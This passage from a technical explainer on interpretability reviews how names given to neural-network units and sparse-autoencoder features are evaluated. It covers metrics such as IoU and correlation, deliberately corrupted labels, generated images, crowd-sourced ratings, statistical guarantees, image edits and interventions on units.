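A test that measures only precision gives "animal" a perfect score, because everything that activates the unit is an animal. A test that measures only recall gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Only IoU singles out "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

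In the most common human test, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the name fits them. This measures precision, or something close to it, so it can't detect a name that is too broad.

### A common form for the tests

Most tests of unit names fit one framework, which Oikarinen and colleagues call NeuronEval. A name's score is some measure of similarity between $a$, the list of the unit's activations on the probing inputs, and $c$, the list of the concept's presence values.

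Tests differ in the similarity metric, the source of the concept labels, the probing dataset, and whether an entry stands for a whole input or a part of it, such as a pixel or a word. The probing images used for the test should also differ from those used to choose the name, because otherwise a name can score well by fitting chance patterns in one dataset.

The framework covers 18 metrics, drawn from 19 earlier studies and from standard statistics. One of them is the Pearson correlation,

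$$\rho=\frac1n\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. It is high when the unit is more active than usual on the inputs that contain the concept and less active on the rest.

### Damaging the labels on purpose

To find out which metrics can be trusted, Oikarinen and colleagues start with a unit and its correct name, then corrupt the concept labels. In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. The metric's score should fall in both cases. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of the units, both for real units and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

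Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 images in 10,000 that show a Komondor. If the label list contains all 10 and 10 wrong ones, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the two lists still agree on nearly every image. F1 falls to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71. If the list instead contains only 5 of the 10 Komondors, F1 again falls to 0.67, but the AUC stays above 0.999. Most metrics that fail do so on rare concepts like this one. Many SAE features are rarely active, so they are hard to test with such metrics.

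The table shows the percentage of real units whose score fell in each test, averaged over image and language models. The last column gives the result of a separate test on units with known names.

| Metric | Labels deleted | Labels added | Known names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
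| Difference in means | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.70 |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 58.8 | 0.80 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |
| Cosine | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |

Only the last five metrics pass. WPMI is borderline, passing with some settings and failing with others. Replacing the random changes with real broader and narrower classes, such as a superclass of a dog breed, gave almost the same results.

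These tests hold the unit fixed and change the concept, so they directly test description. In localisation the concept is fixed and the units vary, so the errors are reversed. A search that scores units only by precision can return one that is active on a single dog and nothing else, while a search that uses only recall can return one that is active on everything. F1, IoU and correlation penalise both errors.

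Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had a language model predict a neuron's activations from its description, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. To save computation, they used only the neuron's top inputs and some random ones. Huang and colleagues (2023) instead generated texts that fitted a description to see whether the neuron was active on them, and separately checked whether existing texts that activated the neuron fitted the description. Oikarinen and colleagues report that descriptions with very high correlations could have fairly low F1 scores. The row for top and random inputs explains this discrepancy.

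Random sampling is the likely cause. In the Komondor example, 25 random images have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 10 wrong ones, so a name that is too broad usually goes undetected.

### A million pairs with known answers

The last column of the table comes from a test on more than a million pairs of units and names. The units' correct names are known, and most of the units come from the last layers of classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pair with each metric, ranked the pairs by score, and calculated the area under each ranking's precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one. For example, if the only three correct pairs rank first, second and fourth, the shares of pairs that are correct down to those ranks are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the area is their average, about 0.92.

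Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. The test pools all units and names into one ranking, so it also penalises a metric that gives one unit high scores for every name. This probably contributed to the poor result for the difference in means, which is larger for units with larger activations. Correlation avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation.

Cosine came second but has a serious weakness. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine's result for that model fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while all other metrics' results stayed the same. The next layer could cancel such a constant, so the constant gives no information about what the unit represents.

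Last-layer units are convenient, but training makes each of them follow one class. Hidden units aren't trained this way and may respond to several things or to something without a name. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too much on this ranking for hidden units, and the same caution applies to CLIP-Dissect's high accuracy on last-layer units. The two tests with damaged labels are better evidence for hidden units, because they included such units and because the failures on rare concepts follow from the formulas.

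### Generated pictures

For hidden units, someone has to supply the concept labels. *CoSy* does this by generating images of the concept, so it can test any name that an image generator can illustrate.

1. An image generator draws pictures of the name under test.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the unit's mean activation on each.
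3. The program computes two scores. One is the AUC for separating the generated pictures from the control photographs by the unit's activation. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs.

The researchers first tried the method on last-layer units of four classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. The units responded only slightly more strongly to generated pictures of a class than to real ones.

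They then tested names for 50 hidden units in the second-to-last layer of each of several networks. In ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN, which is no better than chance. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by their AUC. MILAN's score may be low partly because some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard for the generator to draw. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

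A unit could reach an AUC of 0.95 for a concept even if most of the images that activate it most strongly show something else. With 50,000 control photographs, that score means that on average 2,500 of them activate the unit more than a generated picture does, while an ImageNet class has only 50 photographs in a set of that size.

The test labels a control photograph as negative even if it shows the concept, so some positive labels are always missing. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, this favours metrics like the AUC, whose scores barely change when labels are missing. But these metrics also cannot detect a name that is too narrow. Pictures of terriers will activate a general dog unit, so "terrier" will score about as well as "dog".

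One remedy is to use generated pictures only to measure recall, measure precision by asking people about the unit's top images, and combine the two into an F1 score. Another is to have a separate model label every image, including the control photographs.

### Asking people about more than the top images

People can also label inputs from across a unit's whole range of activations, but this is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling 50,000 images to test one name for one unit costs about $600. The researchers reduced this to $2.16 by choosing the images carefully and combining the ratings better.

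A random sample would be nearly useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 180 has only about a 16% chance of containing even one example. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, derives a better sample from the formula for the correlation. The correlation is the average over all images of

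$$h(x_i)=\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}.$$

We can estimate this average from images drawn with any probabilities $q(x)$, as long as $q$ gives every image some chance. If $p(x)$ is the probability under uniform sampling, then

$$\mathbb E_p[h(x)]=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}h(x)\right].$$

An image that is 50 times as likely to enter the sample therefore counts for one fiftieth as much. The estimate varies least when $q$ is proportional to $|h|$, so the best images to show are those that contribute most to the correlation. The true labels $c_i$ are unknown before the study, so the researchers used SigLIP's estimates to choose 80% of the sample and drew the rest uniformly. Unlike the sample of top and random inputs, this sample is weighted to correct for the uneven selection.

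The second difficulty is that raters make mistakes, which the researchers estimate happens about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The researchers therefore collected three ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present. If this probability starts at 5%, three "yes" ratings raise it to 66%, but two "yes" ratings and one "no" raise it only to 15%, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

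The main study covered 100 hidden units in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with names from five methods. Testing the 1,000 pairs of a unit and a name cost $2,160 in total. Names from Linear Explanations, here limited to one concept per unit, had the highest correlation with the units' activations, but even the best average correlations were about 0.2. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones.

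Such low values can come from poor names or from the units themselves, and it is hard to tell which. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise this problem for SAE features in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explanation describes it badly, or that the judge applies the explanation badly.

The researchers also ran a small test of localisation. For each class in three other datasets, they looked up the ResNet-50 unit whose name was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation identified the class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average AUC was 0.79 with names from Linear Explanations and 0.76 with names from CLIP-Dissect. Both are clearly better than chance (0.5), but the test does not show whether a unit with a different name would have identified the class better.

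### When the judge resembles the method

The human study uses SigLIP to help choose the images and takes its estimate as the starting probability in Bayes' rule. SigLIP also supplied the concept labels from which Linear Explanations chose its names. The weights correct for SigLIP's effect on which images are chosen, but nothing corrects for its effect on the starting probability.

Changing the starting probabilities changed the results for ViT-B/16, even though the human ratings were the same. With SigLIP's estimates, the average correlation was 0.245 for Linear Explanations and 0.157 for CLIP-Dissect. With 5% for every image, the correlations were 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference between the methods was no longer statistically significant. Noise in the human ratings is enough to explain why both correlations fell. But the correlation fell by 58% for Linear Explanations and by about 40%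 for CLIP-Dissect, so SigLIP's estimates probably favoured Linear Explanations, which had used SigLIP to help choose its names.

A wrong name is more likely to pass the test when no people take part. CLIP-Dissect gave the name "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue. If a CLIP-like judge gives blue images high scores for "underwater", the name will pass, although a person looking at a blue car would reject it.

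*Beyond Top Activations* recommends SigLIP alone as a cheap substitute for human raters, with errors only about 15% higher than in the human study. That comparison used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. On abstract words or medical images, the judging model and the naming method are more likely to make the same mistakes, so an independent check matters more. *CoSy* is only partly independent, because its developers used CLIP's embedding space to choose their image generator and prompts.

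### Whether a match holds beyond the probing images

Even perfect labels cover only a sample of inputs. Yan and colleagues ask when the best name on a probing dataset is also among the best for the population the data came from. They call such a name *faithful*. A name is *stable* if it stays the same when the probing data change.

Their guarantee of faithfulness needs a finite concept set and probing inputs drawn independently from the population. Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin such that one name's measured score differs from its true score by more than $r(\delta)$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. With $|C|$ names, each gets an equal share of the allowed risk, so all measured scores lie within $r(\delta/|C|)$ of the true ones with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The chosen name $\hat c$ may look better than it is by this margin, and the truly best name $c^*$ may look worse by the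 same margin. Therefore

$$s(u,\hat c)\ge s(u,c^*)-2\,r(\delta/|C|).$$

For accuracy, $r(\delta)=\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 50,000 images, 20,000 names and $\delta=0.05$, the chosen name's accuracy is at most 0.023 below that of the best name. This guarantee is of little use for a unit active on 0.1% of images, because a name that fits no image has an accuracy of 0.999.

The formula for IoU is the same, except that $n$ counts only the images on which the unit is active or the concept is present. The chosen name's IoU is at most about 0.10 below the best if the unit is active on 2,500 images, but can be as much as 0.33 below if it is active on 250. So the metric with the tightest guarantee fails both tests with damaged labels, while a better metric needs far more data. Yan and colleagues could not derive such formulas for correlation, but in simulations its error shrank roughly in inverse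 proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many images.

"Faithful" here means close to the best name on the list under the chosen metric. Even the best name may describe the unit poorly, and the metric may give high scores to the wrong names.

The stability guarantee also requires that the right name be in the concept set and that its true score exceed every other name's by some gap $\Delta$. In the accuracy example above, with a gap of 0.03, the probability that a single run picks the wrong name is below 0.00001. With a gap of 0.02, the formula gives no guarantee. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "hound" can easily have scores too close together to meet the gap requirement.

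Without such a guarantee, Yan and colleagues' resampling can still measure stability directly. The table shows, averaged over units, how often the most common name appeared in 100 runs and how many different names it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, most common name | Network Dissection, most common name | CLIP-Dissect, names for 90% | Network Dissection, names for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
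| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Network Dissection is much more stable on ViT-B/16 than on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, so stability depends on the combination of method and model. A stable name can still be wrong, but checking stability takes little extra computation. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the networks had to process the images only once.

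### Changing one thing in the picture

A unit can match a concept on every available photograph because it responds to something that always appears with the concept. Editing the photographs can separate the two. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) first match SAE features to human labels, then test the matches on pairs of images that differ in a single labelled property.

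The labels come from two datasets, one of birds with attributes such as a spotted breast, and one of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Since a concept may be split across several features, the method builds a small group of features that cover different examples.

1. It picks the feature whose activity best matches the labelled images.
2. It sets aside the images on which that feature is active.
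3. It picks the feature that best matches the remaining labelled images, and repeats this until F1 stops improving or the group has three features.

Suppose ten images show striped birds. Feature A is active on images 1 to 6, feature B on 1 to 5 and feature C on 7 to 9, and none is active on any other image. Alone, A has the highest F1 (0.75), then B (0.67), then C (0.46). The method picks A and then C, which together cover nine images and have an F1 of 0.95. A and B, the two best features individually, together cover only six. The group counts as active if any member is active, unlike the groups that Zhang and colleagues study, which need every member to be active.

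In the second test, an image generator edits a photograph so that, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. A classifier and then a person check the edits. The score is the change in the share of images on which the group for the added property is active, minus the same change for the removed property. If the edits raise the share for the "spotted" group by 40 percentage points and lower the share for the "solid" group by 30, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

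Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one, which several earlier measures of SAE quality failed to do. But the two tests sometimes gave conflicting results for trained SAEs. On birds, Top-K SAEs matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 features, while their score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Some matches in the larger SAEs therefore probably relied on things that accompany an attribute rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, although the best size differed between datasets and types of SAE.

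The score records only whether a feature is active, so a feature whose activation falls from 5 to 0.1 when the spots disappear counts as unchanged. The test also doesn't show how the model uses the features, because the edits change the picture and not the features themselves.

### Changing the unit itself

The third claim, about the output, needs a different experiment. In the notation of Oikarinen and colleagues, we can write the model's output as

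$$f(x)=F\big(a_u(x),\,a_{\neg u}(x)\big),$$

where $a_u$ is the unit's activation, $a_{\neg u}$ stands for the activations of all the other units in the layer, and $F$ is the rest of the network. All the tests so far concern the step from $x$ to $a_u$. An intervention replaces $a_u(x)$ with a value $z$ and measures how the output changes. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the absence of this second step perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

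Switching a unit off tests whether the model's behavior depends on it. Setting it to a high value on inputs without the concept tests whether the unit is enough to make the model behave as if the concept were there. These interventions can show that a unit has little influence even when its name fits, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they switched off neurons for gender and occupation.

A change in the expected direction is weak evidence for a match unless results for other concepts stay the same. If switching off a "dog" unit lowers accuracy by 20 points for dogs and by 18 for cats and horses, "dog" describes the unit poorly. The interventions with MICLIP's units measured accuracy only on the class in question, so they cannot rule out similar changes in other classes. When Wu and colleagues tried to make an audio model forget one class of sound, changing the units they first chose harmed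 performance slightly more on the other classes than on that one. Switching off random units with similar activations is another useful comparison, since it shows how much damage any such change would do.

The opposite error is to miss a real match because other units can take over. Suppose a model answers "dog" if either of two units is active. Switching off just one doesn't change the answer, so a researcher may conclude that the unit plays no part. Switching off both would reveal their role, but a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test, and the backup may be in a later layer. Gandelsman and colleagues found that later layers in CLIP made up for much of the loss in this way. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence against a match than finding a specific effect is for one.

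A unit's effect on the output also doesn't show what the unit responds to. Switching off a unit that responds to fur may lower accuracy for dogs more than for any other class, even though the unit is just as active on bears.

We can link the two steps by combining an edited picture with an intervention. Suppose adding spots to a picture of a bird raises the model's probability for a certain species from 0.2 to 0.6. We can repeat the edit while holding the "spotted" unit at its activation from before the edit. If the probability rises only to 0.5, a quarter of the effect depended on the change in that unit. The rest reached the output by other routes. These may include backup units, so a quarter could understate what the unit would do on its own.
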